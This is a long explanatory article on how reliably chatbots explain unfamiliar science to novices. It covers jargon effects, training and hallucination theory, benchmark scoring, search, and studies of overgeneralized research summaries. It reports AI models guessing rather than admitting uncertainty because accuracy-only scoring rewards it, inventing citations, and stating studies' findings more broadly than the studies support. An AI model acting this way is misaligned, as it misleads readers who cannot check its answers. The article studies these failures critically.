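# How reliable are language models' explanations of unfamiliar science? Accuracy, length, citations and prompting

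## What a novice asks of a chatbot, and what the chatbot does

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let people exchange messages with such a model. People ask them about subjects they have never studied, such as how an mRNA vaccine works, what a gravitational wave is, or whether a drug in the news works as reported. The explanations are fluent and often correct. Researchers in computer science, psychology and medicine have tried to measure how often they are wrong and in what ways, and the results depend a good deal on how a good explanation is defined.

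Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 42% use chatbots to search for information, which is 86% of those who use chatbots at all. Machine-written explanations probably reach more people than that, since 60% of adults in the same survey read the AI summaries above search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Neither figure is specific to science, and OpenAI's breakdown of ChatGPT traffic doesn't separate out science either. Practical guidance made up 28.1% of consumer requests in September 2026, but that category combines tutoring with how-to advice and fitness questions (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Requests for information made up about another fifth (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*).

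Suppose a reader who last took physics at sixteen asks a chatbot why some hard candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. Within seconds, the chatbot writes five paragraphs about how breaking sugar crystals separates electric charge, how electrons strike nitrogen in the air, and how a wintergreen flavouring absorbs ultraviolet light and gives it off again as blue. The answer uses the word "triboluminescence" and links to four journal articles. The physics is right, but the reader has no way of knowing that, because the answer would have read just as well with oxygen in place of nitrogen. The reader could open the articles to check, but they would be harder to follow than the answer.

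This reader is a novice, meaning someone without training in the subject of the question, however educated otherwise. A surgeon who asks about monetary policy is a novice in that conversation. A physicist who asked the same candy question would know roughly what a spark in air looks like, would question the part about oxygen, and could correct the answer, whereas the novice has only the answer to go on.

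People relied on explanations they couldn't check long before chatbots. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) observe that people without specialist training often learn science through experts' explanations, which they can't test directly. Their example is someone with no molecular biology judging an explanation of why an mRNA vaccine works. That person can judge it indirectly, by who is speaking, whether the speaker has the right credentials, and whether the explanation sounds like real science.

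Cruz and Lombrozo tested one of these indirect cues, technical vocabulary, in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. For the candy question, one group read a circular explanation, which only restated what it was supposed to explain: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Other groups read the same sentence with jargon about colliding "charged leptons" (the family of particles that includes electrons) either added to the plain words or replacing them. Participants rated the plain version about 2.8 for how satisfying it was. Adding jargon raised that rating by roughly 0.7 points without making the explanation easier to understand, and replacing plain words with jargon raised it by 0.4 while making the explanation harder to understand. Participants seem to have assumed that the unfamiliar words supplied the missing explanation. The effect persisted when the experimenters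 used made-up words, such as "dryholysis" instead of "hydrolysis".

This result has limits. In a parallel experiment, a complete explanation in plain words scored 4.4, well above the circular one with jargon, and adding jargon to a complete explanation did not make it more satisfying. Laypeople could also tell that the circular version without jargon had something missing. The first experiments covered only three phenomena, and the experimenters wrote the texts themselves, so the results are about readers, not chatbots. Still, the result matters more for chatbots' explanations than for people's. A person usually needs years of training to talk fluently about base excision repair, so that fluency is some evidence of knowledge. A language model uses the same vocabulary fluently whether its sentences are right or wrong.

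Experts also have tacit knowledge that a novice cannot get from reading, however careful. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had chosen to ignore a fringe paper. The decision rested largely on tacit knowledge, which the physicists had built up mostly by talking to one another inside a closed group. Collins and Thorne argue that language models do not have access to this talk. If they are right, the novice and the chatbot both lack the knowledge that experts use to tell sound work from eccentric work when the written record contains both. The argument rests on a single case, though, and expert opinion does leave evidence in print, in review articles, in textbooks and in which papers go uncited. One would have to measure how well a model can infer expert opinion from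 that evidence.

How novices check an answer is less clear. In a preliminary study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people who used ChatGPT to answer factual questions took contradictions within a response as a sign of unreliability and looked for sources to verify its details. Those people had a task to get right. In everyday use, at least for politics, visible checking is rare. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, found that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of the conversations about politics and cited an outside source of their own in 0.36%. Science may differ, and the conversations don't show whether a user opened a link, but these rates are still very low.

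### From the question to the answer

The prompt is everything the user types or attaches for the model to respond to. It may be one line about candy, or a line and a forty-page PDF. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "tiny discharges of static", for example, "electricity" might get 95%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A five-paragraph answer takes several hundred or a thousand rounds.

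The probabilities come from training. Developers gather a very large body of text from the web, books, journals and computer code, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. Each prediction has a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.05 when that probability is 95%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

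Most of what people have written about static electricity is correct, so a program that predicts such writing well will mostly produce correct sentences about it. But the penalty measures only how well the prediction matches the text, and nothing in the basic procedure checks a sentence against the world. When the model has little information to draw on, it still produces a next token, and the sentence is still grammatical and in the right register. A plausible statement of this kind is called a hallucination if it is false or has no basis in the model's sources. The term is a bit misleading because it suggests a malfunction, when the same procedure produces both hallucinations and correct statements.

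Prediction alone does not make a chatbot. A model with only this first training continues documents, and if the prompt is a question it may well continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore go on to train it on example conversations, and then on choices. In preference training, people or other models look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers train the chatbot on those picks. A common method goes through a reward model, a second model that learns from the choices to give any answer a score *r*. The usual formula links scores to choices like this:

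P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

A chatbot acquires its helpful, orderly manner at this stage, and a novice's difficulty can affect the training here too. The scores record what judges picked, and a judge who knows no physics has to choose between two accounts of sparking candy much as the novice would, by how they read. One known consequence is length bias, judges' liking for longer answers. Developers can hire specialists as judges, and they also train models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as sums and computer code. Many current models write out their working before they answer, which helps a great deal on problems like those. Explanations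 for laypeople are harder to check, because there is no answer key for whether five paragraphs on triboluminescence were accurate and well chosen for somebody who stopped studying physics at sixteen.

### Memory, search and research

So far the model has answered from memory, meaning the numbers set during training. These numbers don't reliably record which document contributed what. If the user asks for references, the model predicts those one token at a time too, and the result may be a real article or a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. The training data also ends at a certain date, so a finding from last month is missing unless the user pastes it into the prompt.

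A search-augmented model retrieves web pages or documents before or while it answers. For the candy question, it would send a query such as "triboluminescence wintergreen mechanism" to a search engine. The software then adds passages from the resulting pages to the prompt, and the model uses both to write an answer with links. Search used to be an extra, but OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to all logged-in free users in December 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. Search gives the model newer material and gives the reader links to follow. However, the model still composes each sentence by prediction, drawing on both the retrieved passages and its memory, and it places the links by prediction too. A linked page can therefore be real and relevant without containing the claim it is cited for. Search also brings in errors from the pages it finds.

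A deep research agent repeats the cycle many times. It splits the question into parts, searches, reads, uses what it has read to search again, and after several minutes delivers a long report with citations, sometimes dozens of them. This can be very useful for a specialist who wants a first pass over a literature. The novice with the candy gets much more evidence but also has much more to check, and won't open sixty links if they were never going to open four.

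The three ways of answering look much alike on the screen, and chatbots often switch between the first two without the user asking. Working links are the best visible sign that the chatbot searched. Studies need to specify which way they tested, because a model's error rate when answering from memory may be a poor guide to its error rate with search.

### Four questions about one answer

People who ask whether chatbots can explain science reliably may have any of four things in mind.

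1. Is the answer true? This includes whether it keeps to what the studies found or claims more.
2. Does it suit this reader, in its vocabulary, its length and the knowledge it presupposes?
3. Do its sources exist, and do they back the statements that cite them?
4. Does the reader end up understanding, in the sense of being able to explain the thing afterwards or use it correctly?

The candy example shows that an answer can have some of these qualities and lack others. A chatbot might say that friction heats the sugar until it glows, and link to a hobbyist's page that makes the same claim. That answer suits the reader and matches its source, but it is false. One of the jargon versions from the experiments, "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released", is true but incomplete, and it is useless to someone who has never heard of a lepton. The chatbot could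 also give the correct account in plain words (crushing the sugar makes static electricity, the discharge releases energy, and something in the candy absorbs that energy and gives it off as visible light) but link to an article about lightning that never mentions sugar. A reader could learn the right explanation from that answer and be badly misled about where it came from. Even with the right link, the same reader may feel they understand the answer but be unable to say the next day where the light comes from.

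Researchers mostly measure these one at a time, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on another. The last, the reader's understanding, is the easiest to mistake for satisfaction, which is much easier to measure. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025), a crowdsourced study of machine-written summaries for laypeople, scored preference and comprehension separately and, based on its findings, called for evaluations that look past surface quality.

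Cruz and Lombrozo's later experiments suggest how a reader might notice the difference alone. When participants had to answer a follow-up question about a circular explanation, its jargon appealed to them less. Writing their own explanation of the phenomenon also helped. Their satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain version rose slightly. In the last experiment, participants read explanations and then produced their own for others to grade. Those who had read jargon and could not reproduce it were especially poor at predicting their grades.

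## Why models make more mistakes on rarely written-about subjects

The accuracy of a model's answer depends a good deal on how much people have written about the subject. Thousands of pages, from children's books to journal articles, explain how vaccines work, so a model's training data repeats the same facts many times. A subfield with forty active researchers may have a few dozen papers and no encyclopedia entry. Because no popular book covers the small subfield, novices are more likely to need a chatbot to learn about it and have a harder time checking what the chatbot writes.

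Models can make mistakes much more often on rarely written-about subjects than on well-documented ones. When OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking with web browsing on well-documented topics in 2025, about 1% of its claims were wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, also with web search, on detailed questions based on research papers. It counted 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 53% of GPT-5.2-thinking's as hallucinated. Its stricter counting explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

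### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the problem with a theorem about base models, which have had only the first stage of training, predicting the next token. Even if every sentence in the training text were true, such a model would still write some false ones, and one can estimate the minimum number from the text.

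The argument distinguishes facts that follow patterns from facts that don't. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can spell a word correctly even if the word was rare in its training text. But nothing in a person's name or career indicates their birthday, so a model whose training text lacked the date can only guess among 365 days. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

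Only some scientific facts follow from more general ones. A model with plenty of physics in its training can explain why crushed sugar gives off light, even if few pages discuss sugar, because the explanation follows from general facts about electric charge and gases. But the year somebody first measured the effect in a particular mineral and the size of the sample don't follow from other facts.

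Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked a question whose answer was missing from its training text. Suppose an entomologist nets 100 moths, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text are the only mention of that birthday, then roughly 20% of later birthday questions, drawn in the same proportions, will be about people whose birthday the text never gave. A model may well memorize a fact that was mentioned only once, but the number of such facts matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the text.

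A base model could avoid errors by writing "I don't know" when a date is missing from its training data. It mostly won't, because it is trained to match that text, and obituaries with dates are far more common than obituaries stating that the date is unknown. When asked about someone who isn't in the data, the model gives a date about as often as an obituary would, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are false.

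The proof turns writing into sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods, and use the model to sort them by marking as true whatever it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. For facts absent from the training text, sorting is a coin toss, wrong half the time, so writing goes wrong nearly every time. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, this leads to a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

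err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of training statements that are the only mention of their fact. |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training statements. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. Training the model to predict text pushes δ towards zero.

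With a billion statements about birthdays, sr at 20% and δ at zero, the second and third terms are each about 0.5 percentage points, so at least 19% of the model's answers will be false. With ten million statements, this lower bound drops to about 15%. With 100,000, the third term alone is 33 points, so the lower bound falls below zero and is uninformative. A small subfield may well offer no more statements than that, so nobody can apply the theorem to it rigorously, though its reasoning still applies.

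The theorem also assumes that correct answers are random, that each can be written in only one way, and that the training text has no errors. Real text contains mistakes, which should make models err more often, but much of science is not random, which should reduce their errors. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had an earlier version of the result, which did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. Invented citations fit the bound poorly, even though they seem to be an obvious case of rare facts, because authors advertise their papers in many places.

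This minimum error rate applies to base models, but people normally chat with models that have been trained further. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and printed "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also concludes that models can decline to answer, even though some questions will always be unanswerable.

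### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers train base models further partly to get rid of such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive because most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and zero from declining to answer, and guessing has the higher expected score whenever that chance is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

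Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses 3 points. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*). At 60% confidence, that is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, which is worse than the zero for declining. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so answering is better. The break-even point is 75%, and it would change with a different penalty.

In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving four models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark and telling them how the scoring worked. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

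The same experiment shows how ranking models by accuracy can penalize caution. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. When the questions did not mention any scoring, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%. It also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%, because some of the withheld answers were correct, so the cautious version would score seven points lower on a leaderboard that counts right answers. For a novice, who can't tell which answers are wrong, the drop in errors seems well worth the loss of some right answers.

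This shows that the usual scoring favours models that guess. It is less clear how much this scoring causes finished chatbots to guess, because the experiment changed how models answered, not how developers trained them. Training models to be helpful can also encourage guessing. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that don't exist, cites earlier findings that models trained this way tend not to refuse even when a question has no answer.

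Developers appear to respond when the scoring changes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes training on questions labelled "I don't know" wherever the public record gives no reliable answer. The developers kept only responses that were fully correct or admitted not knowing, and they took the prompt's wording from a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. However, their examples of questions to decline are mostly ambiguous or out of date, such as calorie counts and current statistics. A model that learns to decline those may not decline an obscure question about marine parasites.

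### How current models do on obscure questions

*Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), an early study of models as explainers of science, tested 16 models on 742 yes-or-no questions about complex scientific concepts. It reported that wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the best known of the models, misled human evaluators. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but misleading wrong answers are still a concern.

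Common facts no longer separate the best models well, according to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), so newer benchmarks test rare ones. The paper's own benchmark has 1,094 questions drawn from little-read web pages, which models must answer from memory. Unlike most quizzes, it also tests whether a model can recall more than one account when sources disagree, as they often do about rarely mentioned facts. A model may recall only one, and a novice who read it would have no reason to suspect a dispute.

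The most useful ongoing comparison is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that asks difficult factual questions in science, health, law and other fields. Scores range from −100 to 100, and models lose points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement over the year is larger than the difference in scores.

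Models reach these scores in very different ways. The table below assumes that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. On that assumption, the published figures imply roughly the following split:

| AA-Omniscience v1.1, autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |

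Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, and a specialist who can spot a bad answer might prefer it. But leaving partial answers aside, about one in four of its answers is wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. A novice would be much better off with Carbon, even though it doesn't fully answer more than a third of the questions.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is a share of the questions that the model did not get right, not of all questions. Artificial Analysis puts it at 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of all. Claims such as the one reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026), that Carbon is the model least likely to hallucinate, may depend on which kind of rate is used.

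Models can also decline to answer more easily in a quiz than in a conversation. The AA-Omniscience prompt gives the model the option to decline, but people rarely offer that option when they ask a chatbot to explain something. Fan and colleagues found that models declined far more often in short quizzes than in long open-ended answers. A five-paragraph explanation can contain thirty claims, and a model may include a claim even if it would decline to answer a direct question about it.

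Fan and colleagues also tried to separate obscurity from other kinds of difficulty. They used the same question templates to ask models about real research papers with fewer than 50 citations and about invented papers, and did the same with artworks. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented, and tended to guess when it was real but little known. This matters for novices because they mostly ask about real things. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title leaves no trace in the training text, while an obscure real one leaves just enough to prompt a guess.

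*PhantomBench* seems to conflict with this, since it presents behaviour on invented concepts as a reliable proxy for behaviour on rare real ones. The two findings may be compatible. The models that make up answers most often about invented concepts could also do so most often about rare ones, even if every model does so more for rare concepts than for invented ones. The evidence on reasoning before answering is also mixed. *PhantomBench* cites work in which training models to reason first made them less likely to decline, whereas GPT-5.2-thinking declined more often than plain GPT-5.2 in Fan and colleagues' quiz, especially on little-known items.

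### How much search helps

Web search nearly solves the problem for single facts that appear on a web page. In the 2026 experiment, GPT-5 at default settings answered 49% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search reaches 95.1%. There is little room left for improvement, because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong.

Details inside research papers are harder to get right. Half of the research questions in Fan and colleagues' benchmark come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. A simulated user asks two follow-up questions after each, and the model has to cite a source for every factual claim. With search, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims that failed the check fell from 84.0% to 29.6%. GPT-5.2-thinking's share fell less, from 75.3% to 52.6%.

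A claim counted as a failure in these percentages if the cited source did not exist or did not contain it, so the failures include true claims with the wrong source. The figures also pool famous papers with obscure ones, and a language model judged the claims, agreeing with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content. Most of the failures that remained when models could search were details that the cited paper did not contain. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to models being unable to open PDF files, the main form in which many papers are available. An obscure subject may have only the PDF, without the web pages that repeat a popular subject's main details in plain text.

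### What solving research problems shows

Frontier models now solve research-level problems but can still get the basics of a small subfield wrong.

Ability does carry over to rarely written-about subjects to some extent. When Fan and colleagues had models answer research questions from memory, the failure rate fell from 96.9% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model of its family, to 91.1% for GPT-5 and 79.4% for the newer GPT-5.2. Strong reasoning should also help with whatever follows from general principles, which includes much of what a novice wants explained. For example, a model that can do research-level physics is unlikely to explain incorrectly why separated charges make a spark.

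Reasoning cannot recover a fact that nothing else implies. A model may be able to derive a theorem from definitions it has seen many times, but it cannot derive which of two proposed mechanisms the forty people in a subfield now accept. They may have settled the question mostly in conversation, like the gravitational-wave physicists whom Collins and Thorne describe. Claude Fable 5.1, from the generation of models that solve research problems, still failed to give a correct answer to about a third of the AA-Omniscience questions.

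In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can also reject failed attempts, so a model may fail ninety-nine times and still solve the problem. A novice who asks for an explanation gets one unchecked attempt, usually the first. A model's success on a hard problem is therefore weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes on ordinary ones. Google DeepMind built a benchmark for this, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model in December 2026 scored 92.4%.

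## How summaries of research claim more than the study found

Many people learn about a new study by asking a chatbot to summarize it. If they paste the paper into the prompt, the obscurity of the subject no longer matters much, because the text contains the facts. The summary can still get the scope of the finding wrong, for example by turning a result about a few hundred patients into a general claim about a drug. A claim that is broader in the summary than in the original text is called an overgeneralization.

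Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, counted overgeneralizations in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three kinds of change, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose a paper reports that of 200 adults aged 50 to 70 who took the drug norvelin for twelve weeks, 62% had less knee pain, compared with 41% of those who took a placebo.

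One change turns a quantified claim into a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "Norvelin relieves knee pain." The reader can no longer tell that more than a third of the patients got no relief, or that the placebo did two-thirds as well. Another change moves the claim from the past tense to the present, as in "Of adults who take norvelin, 62% have less knee pain." This keeps the number but applies it to anyone who takes the drug, including people of 80 and people who take it for years. The last change turns a description into a recommendation, such as "People with knee pain should consider norvelin." Whether they should depends on side effects, price and the alternatives, and the researchers may have left out a recommendation because their trial couldn't support one.

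Real summaries often make several of these changes at once. One trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee report that LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, a claim that omits the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

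### What the count found

Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals, 100 from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full-length clinical articles. The first of three prompts asked only for a summary. The second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third, the accuracy prompt, included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies". Two coders marked each text as broad if its conclusions contained at least one generic, present-tense generalization or recommendation. A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

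Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion as their authors wrote them. The summaries had more in nearly every case:

| Summaries with a broad conclusion, of 100 medical abstracts | Access | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | direct | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | direct | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | direct | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | direct | 19 | not tested |
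| ChatGPT-4o | website | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | website | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | direct | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | website | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | website | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | website | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee chose the first four models in January 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025. The models rarely made the opposite error of narrowing a broad conclusion. None of the newer models did so in more than 7 of 100 summaries.

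The accuracy prompt led every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce more summaries that claimed more than the study found, and it nearly doubled the number for DeepSeek. This is a problem for novices, because asking for accuracy is an obvious precaution when they can't check the summary themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. They also tried only one wording, so other requests for accuracy may not have the same effect.

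For full-length articles, the study also compared the models' summaries with those that experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly broader, with an odds ratio of 4.85 compared with the experts' summaries. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as five times the share of summaries. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 1.2 to 1, or 55% of summaries, which is a large difference but less than three times the experts' share.

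*NEJM Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard, because specialists write it for other specialists. A university press office might do worse, and perhaps no better than the models.

Summaries drew broad conclusions less often at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, which is roughly what people assume ChatGPT uses. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the lower setting for important summaries, though most chatbot websites don't let users change it.

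### What the count depends on

The coders compared each summary with the wording of the original and did not ask whether the broader claim was justified. If ten earlier trials had shown that norvelin works, "norvelin relieves knee pain" would be reasonable to tell a patient, but it would still count as an overgeneralization. Peters and Chin-Yee defend this standard because a user who asks for a summary of a text wants that text's claims, which seems fair. But under the same standard, a summary that faithfully repeats an exaggerated abstract counts as accurate. Such exaggeration can take the form of spin, which is wording that makes a trial's results look better than they were. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that models could detect spin in cancer research when asked to, but still carried it over into plain-language versions. Such a version would mislead a novice, but the coders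 would not count it as an error.

Verb tense affects these figures more than the three categories suggest. The study counts a claim as a generic only if it is in the present tense, so a summary written entirely in the past tense cannot contain one. The counts for the four older models fit this, since under every prompt the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion where the abstract had none equals the number that changed from past to present tense. Recommendations were much rarer, appearing in no more than 10 of 200 summaries. In one of the published examples, the researchers wrote that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". That counted as a shift to a generic, just as the dulaglutide summary did, though it would probably mislead far fewer people.

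A whole text was also counted as broad if it contained a single broad sentence, so longer summaries had more chances to be counted as broad. The statistical analysis did not adjust for length. If the accuracy prompt led some models to write more, the added length could account for part of the prompt's effect.

The problem appears almost entirely in summaries of medical research. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had a broad conclusion, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals. For those 100, the older models' summaries under the simple prompt had between 83 and 91 broad conclusions, which is hardly any change. Conclusions in *Nature* and *Science* are mostly written as general truths already, so a summary can't add much breadth that this method would detect. Conclusions in medical journals are more often in the past tense, which leaves plenty of room to broaden them. The newer models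 summarized only medical texts, so their rates are weak evidence of how a chatbot would summarize a paper on coral reefs or superconductors.

Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to be worse, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They tested the older models mostly through direct access, where the experimenter sends the text straight to the model and sets the temperature, and most of the newer ones through public websites, where the company may add hidden instructions and doesn't disclose the temperature. This difference seems to matter in their own data. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized full articles through direct access, the odds of a broad conclusion were 2.8 times as high in its summaries as in the articles. In three rounds through the ChatGPT website, they were between 4.5 and 9 times as high, although the underlying model was supposedly the same.

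Only the two LLaMA models can be compared directly, because they were tested with the same form of access, temperature, prompt and abstracts. The number of broad summaries rose from 51 with the older model to 89 with the newer one, so at least one family got much worse. The change in other families is less clear. ChatGPT-4.5 produced fewer broad summaries than GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek under the simple prompt had slightly fewer too.

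The advice to prefer Claude for summaries also calls for caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the accuracy prompt produced 24 broad summaries, close to the 20 broad originals among the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40 and ChatGPT-4.5 had 41, a difference too small to guide a choice between them, even though the study lists ChatGPT-4.5, but not Claude 3.7, as significantly different from the abstracts.

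### Are generics wrong for lay readers?

Someone who writes for the public might object that this count penalizes good explanation. People ask a chatbot about a drug to find out whether it works, not what happened to 200 people in a clinic. "Norvelin relieves knee pain" is short and clear, and every reader knows that medicines don't work for everybody. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this objection, granting that generic statements like this one can make science more accessible and that readers reasonably want to know what a result means for them now.

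The objection holds only if lay readers infer the missing limits. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication*. They showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them psychologists or biomedical researchers. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on a five-point scale how widely the finding applied, from only the people studied to all people.

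Laypeople took the generics to apply more widely than the experts did, by about 0.3 points compared with psychologists and 0.5 compared with biomedical researchers. They also found the generics more credible. Experts from other fields did not differ reliably from laypeople, though each of those groups had only about 20 people. This suggests that the more cautious reading comes from knowledge of the field rather than from education in general. A researcher who writes "statins reduce" may mean something narrower than a novice understands.

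In the same experiment, participants overall judged findings less widely applicable, and slightly more credible, when they were stated in the past tense rather than as generics. But the effect on applicability was much weaker for laypeople than for psychologists, whose ratings dropped by about half a point more. Peters and colleagues therefore doubt that switching to the past tense reliably stops lay readers from overgeneralizing. This also makes a low count in the 2025 study weaker evidence that a model's summaries are safe for novices, because that count depends heavily on tense.

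A summary could instead state the limits: "In a twelve-week trial of people aged 50 to 70, about six in ten felt less pain on norvelin, compared with four in ten on a placebo." This is longer than the generic but no harder to understand. The experiment did not test whether such wording works on lay readers. The participants also saw single sentences without context, and 179 of the 192 laypeople had a bachelor's degree. The participants' ratings may partly reflect how broad a sentence sounded rather than how much they believed it.

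Peters and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models rated the findings as more widely applicable than laypeople did, and as much more credible (by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5). When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, 64% of the people who answered chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs, and its stated reason was often that non-experts would find it easier to interpret. DeepSeek chose it in only 4% of its runs and otherwise chose "suggests" or the past tense. These results show that one widely used model favoured the wording that people thought overconfident, but the models' ratings are not beliefs and don't prove why generics appear in summaries.

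### A year of trial summaries at *Science*

Summaries also overstate findings by reporting correlation as causation, which the three categories don't capture. In one abstract from the 2025 study, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This is published as an example of a change of tense, but the change from association to cause seems more serious.

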